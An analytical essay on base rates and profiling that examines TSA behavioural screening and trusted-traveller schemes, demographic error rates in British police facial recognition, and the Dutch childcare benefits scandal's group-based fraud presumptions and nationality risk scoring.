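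Officers also differed widely in how often they referred passengers for extra screening. Some referred nobody, while others referred up to 26 people for every 160 hours worked. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO measured. The TSA suggested that airports have different mixes of passengers, which is possible, but it could not supply the data to test this.

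A small study of a similar programme in another country raises the possibility that officers were responding more to passengers' physical attributes than to their behaviour. GAO says that security officials in the study followed up more often on passengers whom observers had picked for their behaviour than on passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers chose a comparison group with the same physical attributes. They concluded that the original result "was more the result of profiling" than of watching behaviour.

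The TSA later cut its list of suspicious signs from 94 to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support the new list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of these sources provided valid evidence, covering eight of the 36 signs. More than three-quarters of the 178 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. The TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year and moved its officers to ordinary screening.

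Behaviour may still contain useful information. GAO reported in 2017 that the TSA had no data on how effective the programme was, which is different from having data that showed it failed. But attackers are so rare that officers in even a good programme might never screen one. SPOT officials had told GAO by 2010 that they did not know whether the programme had led to the arrest of any terrorist, according to a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*. In that fiscal year, officers picked out about 50,000 passengers and referred about 3,600 to the police.

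### Clearing low-risk passengers instead

Trusted-traveller schemes identify passengers who are probably safe, rather than looking for the few who are dangerous. Members of TSA PreCheck, the best-known American scheme, pay a fee, give their fingerprints and undergo a background check. In return, they usually get quicker and lighter screening.

Suppose that a million people fly and staff can search 100,000 of them, so everyone has a 10% chance of being searched. If 400,000 passengers join a scheme that exempts them after a background check, staff can search 16.7% of the others. The chance of catching an attacker improves as long as fewer than 40% of attackers are members, which means that members are less risky than the average passenger. If 5% of attackers are members, for example, the chance rises from 10% to about 16%. The scheme can therefore work even if the background check misses some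 attackers and nobody knows what a terrorist looks like.

Such schemes are also less open to the pooling error, because they use information that individuals choose to supply about themselves. A frequent business traveller from a country that officials regard with suspicion can, at least in principle, be assessed on their own record rather than the average for that country. But innocent people outside the scheme become more likely to be searched, and some of them will have stayed out because they could not afford the fee or did not want to give their fingerprints.

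The greatest danger is that attackers will join. If staff never searched members, an attacker with a clean record could get through every time. Random searches of members reduce this risk but use up some of the time saved. As one reader of Schneier's blog pointed out, an attacker can also test a secret scoring system by taking a few flights without a weapon and seeing whether staff stop them. An attacker with a membership card would not need to run such tests.

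### How people respond to being targeted

So far we have assumed that each person's risk does not depend on what the screeners do. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2006) that this assumption is the central mistake in the case for profiling. People may offend less if they expect to be caught and more if they do not, so the total amount of crime depends on how strongly each group responds.

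In a hypothetical population of a million travellers, 100,000 belong to a group with a smuggling rate of 6%, and the rest have a rate of 1%. The first group contains 6,000 smugglers and the second contains 9,000. Customs officers move many of their searches to the first group. Its smuggling rate falls to 5%, a decrease of 1,000 smugglers. The other travellers notice that officers rarely stop them, and their rate rises to 1.2%, an increase of 1,800. Searches of the targeted group still find smugglers far more often than other searches, so profiling appears to work, but there are 800 more smugglers than before.

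The total would have fallen if the groups had responded differently. Harcourt thought that groups with high offending rates might respond less to policing than others, for example because their members have fewer legal ways to earn a living. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence on how responses differ between groups, so his argument shows that profiling can increase crime, but not how often it does.

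The Center for Policing Equity's *Racial Profiling and the Unintended Consequence of Reverse Deterrence* describes an experiment by Amy Hackney and Jack Glaser that tested part of this idea. They gave people very difficult word puzzles and an opportunity to cheat. White participants cheated more when they saw the supervisor single out black participants for scrutiny. This supports Harcourt's claim that people outside the profile may feel free to break rules, although cheating at a puzzle is very different from smuggling.

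Harcourt's second objection is that profiling distorts the statistics used to justify it. In the smuggling example, 40% of the smugglers caught by random searches would belong to the first group, which matches its true share. If officers then gave that group 40% of their searches, 80% of the smugglers they caught would belong to it. If they raised its share of searches to 80%, the figure would be 96%. Harcourt called this the ratchet effect. The group's true share of smugglers would still be 40%, and 94% of its members would still be innocent, but someone might mistake the 96% for the chance that a member is a smuggler.

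The economist Nicola Persico showed in 2002 that a ban on profiling can reduce crime, and *Against Prediction* reaches a similar conclusion. These arguments concern many people making their own decisions. *Profiling, Screening, and Criminal Recruitment* points out that Persico's model may suit airports less well, because organisations plan terrorism and large-scale smuggling centrally and choose whom to send.

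An organisation planning an attack can recruit people who don't fit the profile. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) models this as a game in which attackers choose what type of person to send and defenders choose which type to search. Some types are more reliable, meaning more likely to carry out the attack if they get past the checkpoint.

In a simple version, suppose that a reliable recruit who gets through succeeds 80% of the time and an unreliable one 40%, and that defenders can search only one of the two types on any day. If they search each type half the time, attackers will always send reliable recruits and succeed 40% of the time. The defenders' best strategy is to search the reliable type two-thirds of the time, which cuts the attackers' success rate to about 27% whichever type they send. The attackers' best strategy is to send the reliable type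 one-third of the time, so most searches fall on the type they use less.

Profiling still cuts the attackers' success rate by a third here, even though they recruit outside the profile. But that recruitment makes the record of past attacks a bad guide to whom to search. If officials noticed that two-thirds of attackers had been of the unreliable type and shifted searches toward that type, attackers would switch to reliable recruits and succeed more often.

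### Should a screener ignore an accurate statistic?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can use or even know an accurate statistic about a race, religion or nationality without reasoning badly. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved nationality.

Tamar Szabó Gendler argued in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) that people in a society divided by race cannot avoid losing some knowledge or spending extra mental effort. She begins with the black historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner in 1995 at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Her assumption may have reflected an accurate statistic, because black people at the club were far more likely to be staff than members.

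According to Gendler, people who absorb such statistics also acquire associations that automatically affect their judgement, even when they reject those associations. They can avoid this by not absorbing the statistics, but then they neglect base rates that would sometimes make their beliefs more accurate. Or they can absorb the statistics and make an effort to control the associations. She illustrates the first choice with experiments in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to price fire insurance. Some participants became unwilling to charge more in high-risk neighbourhoods once they learned that the residents were mostly black.

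In his reply, *What Are the Cognitive Costs of Racism?* (2013), Joshua Mugg accepts that Gendler has identified a danger but denies that she has shown these costs exist. He argues that the effort of holding back an unwanted association can strengthen an ability. He cites Ellen Bialystok's research on bilingual people, who constantly suppress one language while speaking the other and seemed to gain better mental control from doing so. This part of the reply is weak because later studies have cast doubt on the bilingual advantage, and even if practice does help in the long run, the effort can still distract someone from the task in front of them.

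Gendler's dilemma is also less serious for an airport than for a person. A computer can pick passengers using whatever weights the authorities choose, including equal ones, and it has no unwanted associations to suppress. The dilemma returns when officers search the passengers, since they can see whom the computer has picked and may draw conclusions from that.

Franklin's case does not show that the woman had to choose between accuracy and fairness. He recalled that all the club's attendants were in uniform and that he was not. Anyone who gave proper weight to his clothes would have concluded that he was not an attendant, however many of the black people in the building worked there. Her mistake was the opposite of base-rate neglect, because she relied on his group and ignored clear evidence about him as an individual.

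Jessie Munton offers a different diagnosis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far someone can extend it to new cases. Anyone who believes a statistic also has some idea, usually unspoken, of the circumstances in which it would still hold. That idea can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate, and it then leads to further mistakes.

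For example, customs officers may know that 5% of passengers on a certain route carried drugs last year. If one gang was responsible and the police have since arrested its members, the figure is still true of last year but useless for this year's passengers. The records of past attackers in the recruitment game have the same defect, since they hold only while the defenders keep searching as they did. The pooling error can also fit Munton's description, because a rate may be accurate for travellers from a certain country as a whole but badly wrong for the retired couples among them.

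If Munton is right, people can often avoid misusing a group statistic without ignoring it, by learning what produced it and where it stops applying. Her account is more useful to a screener than Gendler's because it suggests something to check. But it does not settle what to do with a statistic that is both accurate and projectable. If the ten high-risk people in Press's problem all belonged to one religion and the estimates were right, at least nine of them would still be innocent. Staff who followed the square-root rule would nevertheless search each of them nine times as often as anyone in the other group.

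## Police facial recognition in Britain: one error rate for everyone

Facial recognition software measures how closely a face resembles one that the police have on file. Unlike airport staff who profile passengers, it does not have to estimate how dangerous anyone is. A police force can still make the pooling error about the software's false-positive rate, by quoting one rate for everyone when the software wrongly matches people from some groups far more often than others.

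### How a face search works

In a live search, cameras film people walking through a street or station, and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with photographs that police took of people in custody. Officers can also photograph someone with a phone and search on the spot. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, forces across the UK use retrospective searches, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live searches in March 2026.

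The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold that the police have set, a live system alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. A retrospective system adds photographs that score above the threshold to a list of candidates. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator then examines the candidates and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting.

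Even a correct match shows only who someone is. Police used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Two ways to count false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, the period covered by the force's latest annual report. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force gave this as a rate of 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000.

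The denominator here is every face scanned, and hardly any of those faces belong to people on the watchlist. An officer responding to an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is 100% minus the positive predictive value. SE Londoner puts this share at 0.56% for 2025, or about one alert in 180. That is still low, but it is more than 1,500 times the rate per face scanned.

In the force's early trials, the system could look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on the choice of denominator. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) examined six of these trials. According to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019), only eight of the 42 matches proved correct, and the force attacked the findings although it had commissioned the research. Suppose that the cameras scanned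 34,000 faces during those trials. The 34 incorrect matches would then be 81% of all matches but only 0.1% of all faces, so one person could call the system 81% inaccurate and another 99.9% accurate.

False alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to SE Londoner. Better software or a stricter threshold could explain part of the drop, but the share of alerts that are false also falls when more of the people walking past are on the watchlist.

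By June 2026, a British Transport Police trial had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its false-alert rate per face was 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, even though its only alert was false. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Either almost nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed them, and the false-alert rate cannot show which.

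None of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts led to an arrest, but a mistaken stop can still be unpleasant. After a false match, officers held Shaun Thompson, a Londoner, for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge, which the force later announced it had won (*Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*).

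### Eight of the ten

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten false alerts is a small sample, but whether it is surprising that eight involved Black people depends on who walked past the cameras. Suppose the software was equally likely to mismatch anybody. If half of the people scanned were Black, at least eight of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5.5% of the time. If 40% were Black, the figure would be about 1.2%, and if 20% were, less than one in 10,000. The force's reply is therefore convincing only if nearly half of the people it scanned were Black. In that case the error rates might be equal, but the force would have scanned Black Londoners far out of proportion to their share of the city's population.

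### What the national tests found

There is much better evidence about the software, made by the company Cognitec, that searches the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search it about 25,000 times a month. In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

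The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The custody photographs were divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of these searches produced a false positive. The rate varied widely among the six main groups. The last column gives each group's share of arrests in England and Wales, calculated from figures the laboratory used.

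| | Volunteers | False-positive rate | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 8.6% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 69.2% |

Weighting each rate by the number of volunteers reproduces the overall figure:

(53 × 3.0% + 45 × 5.3% + 60 × 9.9% + 51 × 0.4% + 82 × 0.1% + 86 × 0.0%) ÷ 377 = 2.7%

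Black women were 16% of these volunteers but accounted for 58% of the total. Dividing people by ethnicity alone would not have revealed this, because the 5.5% rate for all Black volunteers was far below the women's rate and far above the men's. Age also mattered, with a rate of 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

If searches resembled ordinary police work, with police searching for members of each group in proportion to arrests, the average rate would fall to about 0.55%, mainly because most searches would be for White men. The rate for Black women would still be 9.9%, about 18 times the average.

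Unequal error rates also make results more reliable for some groups than for others. Suppose one search in ten is for someone who is in the database. When a search returns any candidates, they include the right person about 99% of the time for a White woman and about 53% of the time for a Black woman. An investigator who relied on the average error rate would put too much trust in a result for a Black woman.

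These rates may not apply to real searches. The figure for Black women comes from 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be 5% or 15%. The national database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which creates more opportunities for false matches. But Black women probably make up much less than a sixth of that database, which reduces the number of similar faces a search could wrongly return.

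A false positive in a retrospective search puts someone in the database at risk. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture, so innocent Black women whom police have photographed in custody bear most of the risk from failed searches for other Black women.

### The price of a higher threshold

Police can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but they then lose some true matches. The laboratory's results show both effects:

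| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| False-positive rate, Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| True matches found, everyone | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| True matches found, Black men | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| True matches found, Asian men | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than 90% of the false positives and loses fewer than two true matches in 100. Raising it to 0.90 removes the rest but creates a new inequality, because the software then misses 17% of true matches for Black men and 1% for Asian men.

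Errors are much more common at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 0.70, the software returned a false candidate in 71.6% of searches for Black women who were not in the database and 8.4% of those for White men. At 0.75, the rates were 38.5% and 1.6%. As the threshold rises, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the ratio grows, from about nine to 24, as it does in Pollanen's model of surveillance.

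Police preferred the looser setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. According to the Home Office's *Summary*, the chance of finding a true match at the police's setting is over 99%, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the laboratory's test.

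The complaint about fewer suspects is weak by itself, since a stricter threshold is supposed to remove innocent people from the list. Its strength depends on how often the threshold also removes the right person. That may happen more often in practice than in the test, because the volunteers' photographs were generally clear. A blurred CCTV picture of the right person will tend to get a lower score, so a threshold of 0.85 could remove many more true matches than the table suggests.

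### Does human review catch the errors?

The Home Office responds to the bias by saying that people check every result. It says that matches are intelligence, not evidence, and that nobody acts on the software's suggestion alone. If this always worked, a false candidate would take up only a few seconds of an operator's time, and a low threshold would be easy to justify.

The laboratory did not test this, since it measured the software without the operators. Reviewers will also probably find the software's mistakes hard to spot, because it selects the innocent people who look most like the suspect.

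In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that officers did not always follow the rules. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results and acted inappropriately. Some users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

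This does not show how often the software's bias led to a wrongful arrest. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said in 2025 that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to luck than to design.

### A replacement, but not yet

The Home Office received the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

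By then the Home Office had bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale, and at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 the software found every true match and returned no false ones. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until the overall false-positive rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for White men, but the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant.

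This is a great improvement, but the Home Office goes too far when it says the new software is proven to be "without bias". The test still included only 60 Black women. If certain faces tend to cause false matches, a test of 60 people could easily miss a problem that affects one person in 50, and the national database is much larger.

A difference between groups can also be real without being statistically significant. With the old software at a threshold of 0.85, the false-positive rate for Black women was six times the overall rate, but the laboratory considered the variation too small to assess as significant. One of the laboratory's criteria counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not significant, so a system can pass a small test more easily than a large one. The same caution applies to a police summary of the laboratory's test of Corsight's live software, *Accuracy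 and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, which reports no significant differences at two of the three thresholds the laboratory considered. Essex Police had paused live recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the Idemia software early in 2026. In November 2026 it said that forces could start using the software in 2027. Inspectors found that the existing software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The government announced a new law that will require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that can seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry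 into police technology. Its *New inquiry* (2026) notes that attempts to modernise the Police National Database had been abandoned.

### Being scanned more often

Even software with equal error rates would produce more false matches among people whom police scan more often. For live and phone searches, the relation is simple:

false matches per resident = scans per resident of people not on file × false-positive rate

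If police scan members of one group four times as often as members of another, and the software is twice as likely to mismatch them on each scan, the first group will have eight times as many false matches per head. Better software can remove the difference in error rates but not the difference in how often people are scanned.

In 2025, South Wales Police officers used phones to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children, and 24% of the people they selected were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the area's population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). A member of an ethnic minority was therefore about four times as likely as a white person to be scanned. Ethnic minorities made up 11% of people arrested in the area, and the ratio relative to arrests was about 2.6. Neither comparison proves that officers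 selected people unfairly, because neither accounts for why officers scanned each person. Arrests are also not a neutral standard, since they depend partly on whom officers choose to stop.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated how the mix of searches affects who appears in the results. With the old software at a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates and White men 4%. When the mix matched arrests, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix can matter more than the software's bias. That is true of the totals, but Black women were still 9% of the false candidates when they were the subject of only 1% of the searches.

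Being in the database also exposes people to retrospective searches. The inspectors found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so some people risked a false match in searches that should not have included them.

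## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a group presumed guilty

Dutch tax officials stopped childcare payments to hundreds of families at a time because the families used the same childcare agency, whereas a mistaken face search usually puts one innocent person at risk. The officials then demanded back a year or more of payments from parents who had made small paperwork mistakes.

The Dutch state has helped parents pay for childcare since 2005. The Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration pays the allowance in advance and checks claims later. In the early years, a check could come five years after the award. The amount depends on income, so the poorest parents generally receive the most and have the most to repay if something goes wrong. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, traces how these checks became a hunt for fraud.

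### From Bulgarian fraud to CAF 11

In spring 2013 the Dutch media exposed a gang that had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The gang claimed housing and healthcare benefits, not childcare allowance, but the affair led to a tougher approach to all three. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, told benefits staff that enough was enough. That August, senior tax officials set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue "facilitators", people who organise fraud by others (for example, a childcare agency owner who helps parents submit false claims).

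CAF could not stop payments itself. It passed its findings to the Benefits department, which until mid-2016 often acted against all of a suspected facilitator's clients together. The department set a date for their payments to end, and parents had until then to prove their entitlement by submitting many documents. Some parents received no warning.

The best-known case is CAF 11, which concerned a childminder agency called Dadim. A municipal health service had raised concerns about the agency in 2011, and CAF visited 16 childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014, managers decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. Investigators first visited the agency itself in late May. They then consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutors, and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim. But officials kept treating the parents as potential fraudsters, and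 the finance ministry's leaders recognised the mistake only in June 2019.

### Where the 80% came from

In February 2014 CAF's managing director, Mr Blokpoel, told senior colleagues that the team dealt with groups of clients that were 80% "bad" and 20% "good". He later testified that he had no particular evidence for these percentages, and said he had meant them as a warning that innocent parents would suffer along with guilty ones. Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, accepted the approach anyway. In the same month, managers lowered the standard for stopping benefits from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

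The managers agreed to tell politicians about the problem. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone had acted on it. Officials were already stopping payments to whole groups before they had the percentages, so the percentages cannot have been the original reason. But they may have made the practice easier to accept, since they implied that most of the families deserved to have their payments stopped.

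Nobody has established the true share of guilty parents. CAF's investigations of childcare agencies hardly ever led to criminal proceedings, but that is weak evidence because prosecutors need much stronger proof than a benefits office does. Between 2012 and 2019, officials judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of "malice or gross negligence". In a later review of a random sample, 94% of these judgements were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons or share them with the parents, so it does not mean that 94% of the people were innocent.

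Even if the 80% had been right for clients of fraudulent agencies, it would still have been a poor guide to CAF 11, because Dadim's clients did not belong to that reference class once investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

### Three hundred families

Suppose an agency has 300 client families, and officials stop the allowance for all of them. The officials believe that 80% of the families are cheating, but the true share is 20%.

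| | What officials expect (80%) | What happens (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating families who lose the allowance | 240 | 60 |
| Innocent families who lose the allowance | 60 | 240 |
| Innocent families for each cheating one | 0.25 | 4 |

By the threshold rule that doctors use, if 80% of families are cheating, stopping everyone's allowance is worthwhile when the good done by catching a cheating family is more than a quarter of the harm done to an innocent one. If 20% are cheating, the good must be more than four times the harm. A benefit that large is hard to believe, since an innocent family loses roughly the sum that the state saves on a false claim, and may also lose its childcare and fall into debt.

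The error in this example is a wrong base rate, which a better estimate would correct. But officials could also have made a mistake with the correct base rate. Suppose that 80% of the 300 families are cheating. Of the 300, 250 use childminders who help with false claims, and 235 of those families cheat. The other 50 use honest childminders, and only five of them cheat. An official who gives a family in the smaller group an 80% chance of guilt is making the pooling error, because the right figure is 10%. CAF had visited individual childminders before the Dadim decision, so it had at least begun to collect the kind of information that could separate the clients into groups with different risks.

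Good evidence about each family could have corrected either mistake. Suppose 90% of honest families can produce a consistent set of contracts and payment records, but only 5% of cheating families can. An official who starts with an 80% probability that a family is cheating should lower it to about 18% after seeing such a set. One who starts at 20% should lower it to 1.4%.

The Benefits department's rules prevented this correction. Under what the inquiry calls the "all or nothing" approach, officials could reclaim the whole year's allowance over a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, even though the parents had already spent the allowance on childcare. In CAF 11, a family could lose several years' allowance because of one missing document.

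Such flaws were very common. When the Ministry of Social Affairs planned its own campaign against bad childminder agencies in early 2014, it already knew that about 80% of agencies had no timesheets. Its plans still described parents with faulty records as "parents committing fraud". Suppose 80% of honest families have at least one flaw in their papers, and all cheating families do. If 60 of the 300 families are cheating, all 60 will fail the check, but so will 192 of the 240 honest families. That is 84% of the whole group, so an official who counts every flaw as fraud will think the 80% assumption was right. But finding a flaw raises the probability that a family is cheating only from 20% to 24%.

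Veld testified that he accepted the group approach on condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected. This safeguard hardly existed in practice. Staff did not send reminders about missing documents. They explained decisions poorly, took far too long to handle objections and did not review them independently of the person who made the original decision. Parents who went to court often lost, because until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, allowed officials to reclaim the full benefit.

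### Nationality in the risk score

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined the use of nationality, which the parliamentary inquiry did not examine, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The report describes two separate uses, one in a computer model that scored applications and the other in searches for organised fraud.

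The Benefits department had used the model since 2013. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, based on several dozen indicators such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see what had caused a high score. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, but could not by itself make the score high. The authority confirmed that the department used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the department had used it since 2013.

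Nationality has some bearing on entitlement. EU citizens have to be registered with a Dutch municipality, and most other foreigners need a valid residence permit. But the model had no indicator for registration or residence permits. A German registered in Utrecht therefore received the same addition to her score as someone with no right to live in the country. This is the pooling error, since the model treated all foreigners as equally likely to submit an incorrect application, other things being equal.

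The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the indicator in use was unlawful and discriminatory, and that one combining nationality with registration and residence status would have been more accurate. It did not find enough evidence of discrimination by race.

The indicator may have had some predictive value, since the tax authority said it removed the indicator because it had stopped improving the model's predictions. However, the model predicted incorrect applications, and an application can be incorrect because the applicant misunderstood the form. The tax authority said the indicator had stopped helping because better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of incorrect claims. This suggests that at least some of the earlier risk came from honest mistakes.

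### From 150 people to 6,047

CAF and the Benefits department also looked up the nationalities of people connected with a suspected fraud. They believed that a shared background, such as family ties, a neighbourhood or a nationality, could be a sign of organised fraud. The data protection authority found no evidence that information about nationality had ever helped an investigation.

In one case, tax officials noticed that up to 40 people a day were filing income tax returns from a single internet address, which they linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Almost all the returns, from 120 to 150 people, claimed incorrect deductions for gifts. In January 2014 the Benefits department responded by retrieving data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. Of these people, 6,047 had applied for childcare allowance.

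The authority could not find out why a tip about at most 150 people had led to a search of thousands. Even if all 150 had been among the 6,047, they would have made up only 2.5% of that group. The tip concerned tax deductions, not childcare, and the official who passed it on suspected that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were the organisers. When the department did its own analysis, it found no clear link between nationality and misuse, and considered a link with the neighbourhood more likely.

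The following month, the department learned that two identity numbers from an earlier fraud were in use again. It retrieved the details of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare allowance in the previous seven months and classified 246 of them as risky. The reasoning resembles the inverted conditional in the Minneapolis drug case, because the department treated the nationality of a few suspects as a reason to suspect everyone who shared it.

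The officials had no accurate statistic about nationality for these searches, so the case does not raise the question of whether using one would be fair, on which philosophers may disagree. The data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality, according to Computable.

### The officials' reasons

Organised fraud was a real problem, and a system that pays first and checks later is an easy target. Ministers also wanted quick results. Prime minister Mark Rutte chaired a committee on fraud that called for a hard line, although it told parliament in a letter in late 2013 that action should be proportionate. The Benefits department received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. Its director, Gerard Blankestijn, testified that his staff were under great pressure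 and that he had thought fraud was very widespread. Rutte accepted that the emphasis on toughness might have made staff feel they could cross boundaries.

Officials also said that the law required full repayment, although in 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, had told them that they could reclaim part of the allowance and had called the stricter reading merely "arguable". They chose the stricter reading and defended it in court. When the judges upheld it, officials advised Weekers that full recovery was the only legal option. A senior official at the Ministry of Social Affairs also argued that parents were responsible for their own paperwork. That would justify correcting a wrong claim, but not taking back money that a parent had properly spent.

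These reasons explain why officials investigated childcare agencies so vigorously, but not why managers stopped payments to Dadim's clients more than a month before anyone visited the agency.

The 2020 inquiry concluded that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the report of a second inquiry, examined why this had been possible. In written answers about its findings, the Tweede Kamer committee said that the fight against fraud had violated people's fundamental rights and set the rule of law aside.

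### Harm and compensation

Parents who owed money could normally ask to repay only what they could afford, and they could usually stop paying after two years. But parents whom officials judged guilty of malice or gross negligence had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. If they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their cars or force them to sell their homes. Some families faced years on a minimum income.

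A memo from February 2016 proposed applying this label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The House of Representatives inquiry could not establish whether officials carried it out. The proposal would have treated a large debt as proof of bad intent, and the largest debts generally belonged to the parents with the lowest incomes.

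Some affected families also had children taken into care. In EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), one couple describe the recent return of their two daughters from a foster family. The government had promised to review the files of all such children, but in September 2026 parents learned that the review would not happen for the time being.

By late December 2019, 280 of the 287 parents in CAF 11 had received compensation, but the wider scheme has taken much longer. Officials have finished almost all the full assessments of parents' cases and are now dealing with claims for additional damages, according to the government's progress report for the first half of 2026 (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris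 grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month in September. It would need to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to receive an offer by the end of 2027.

The scandal's cost to the state may still grow. In a judgment of 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm that an affected parent's children had suffered. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the judgment (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

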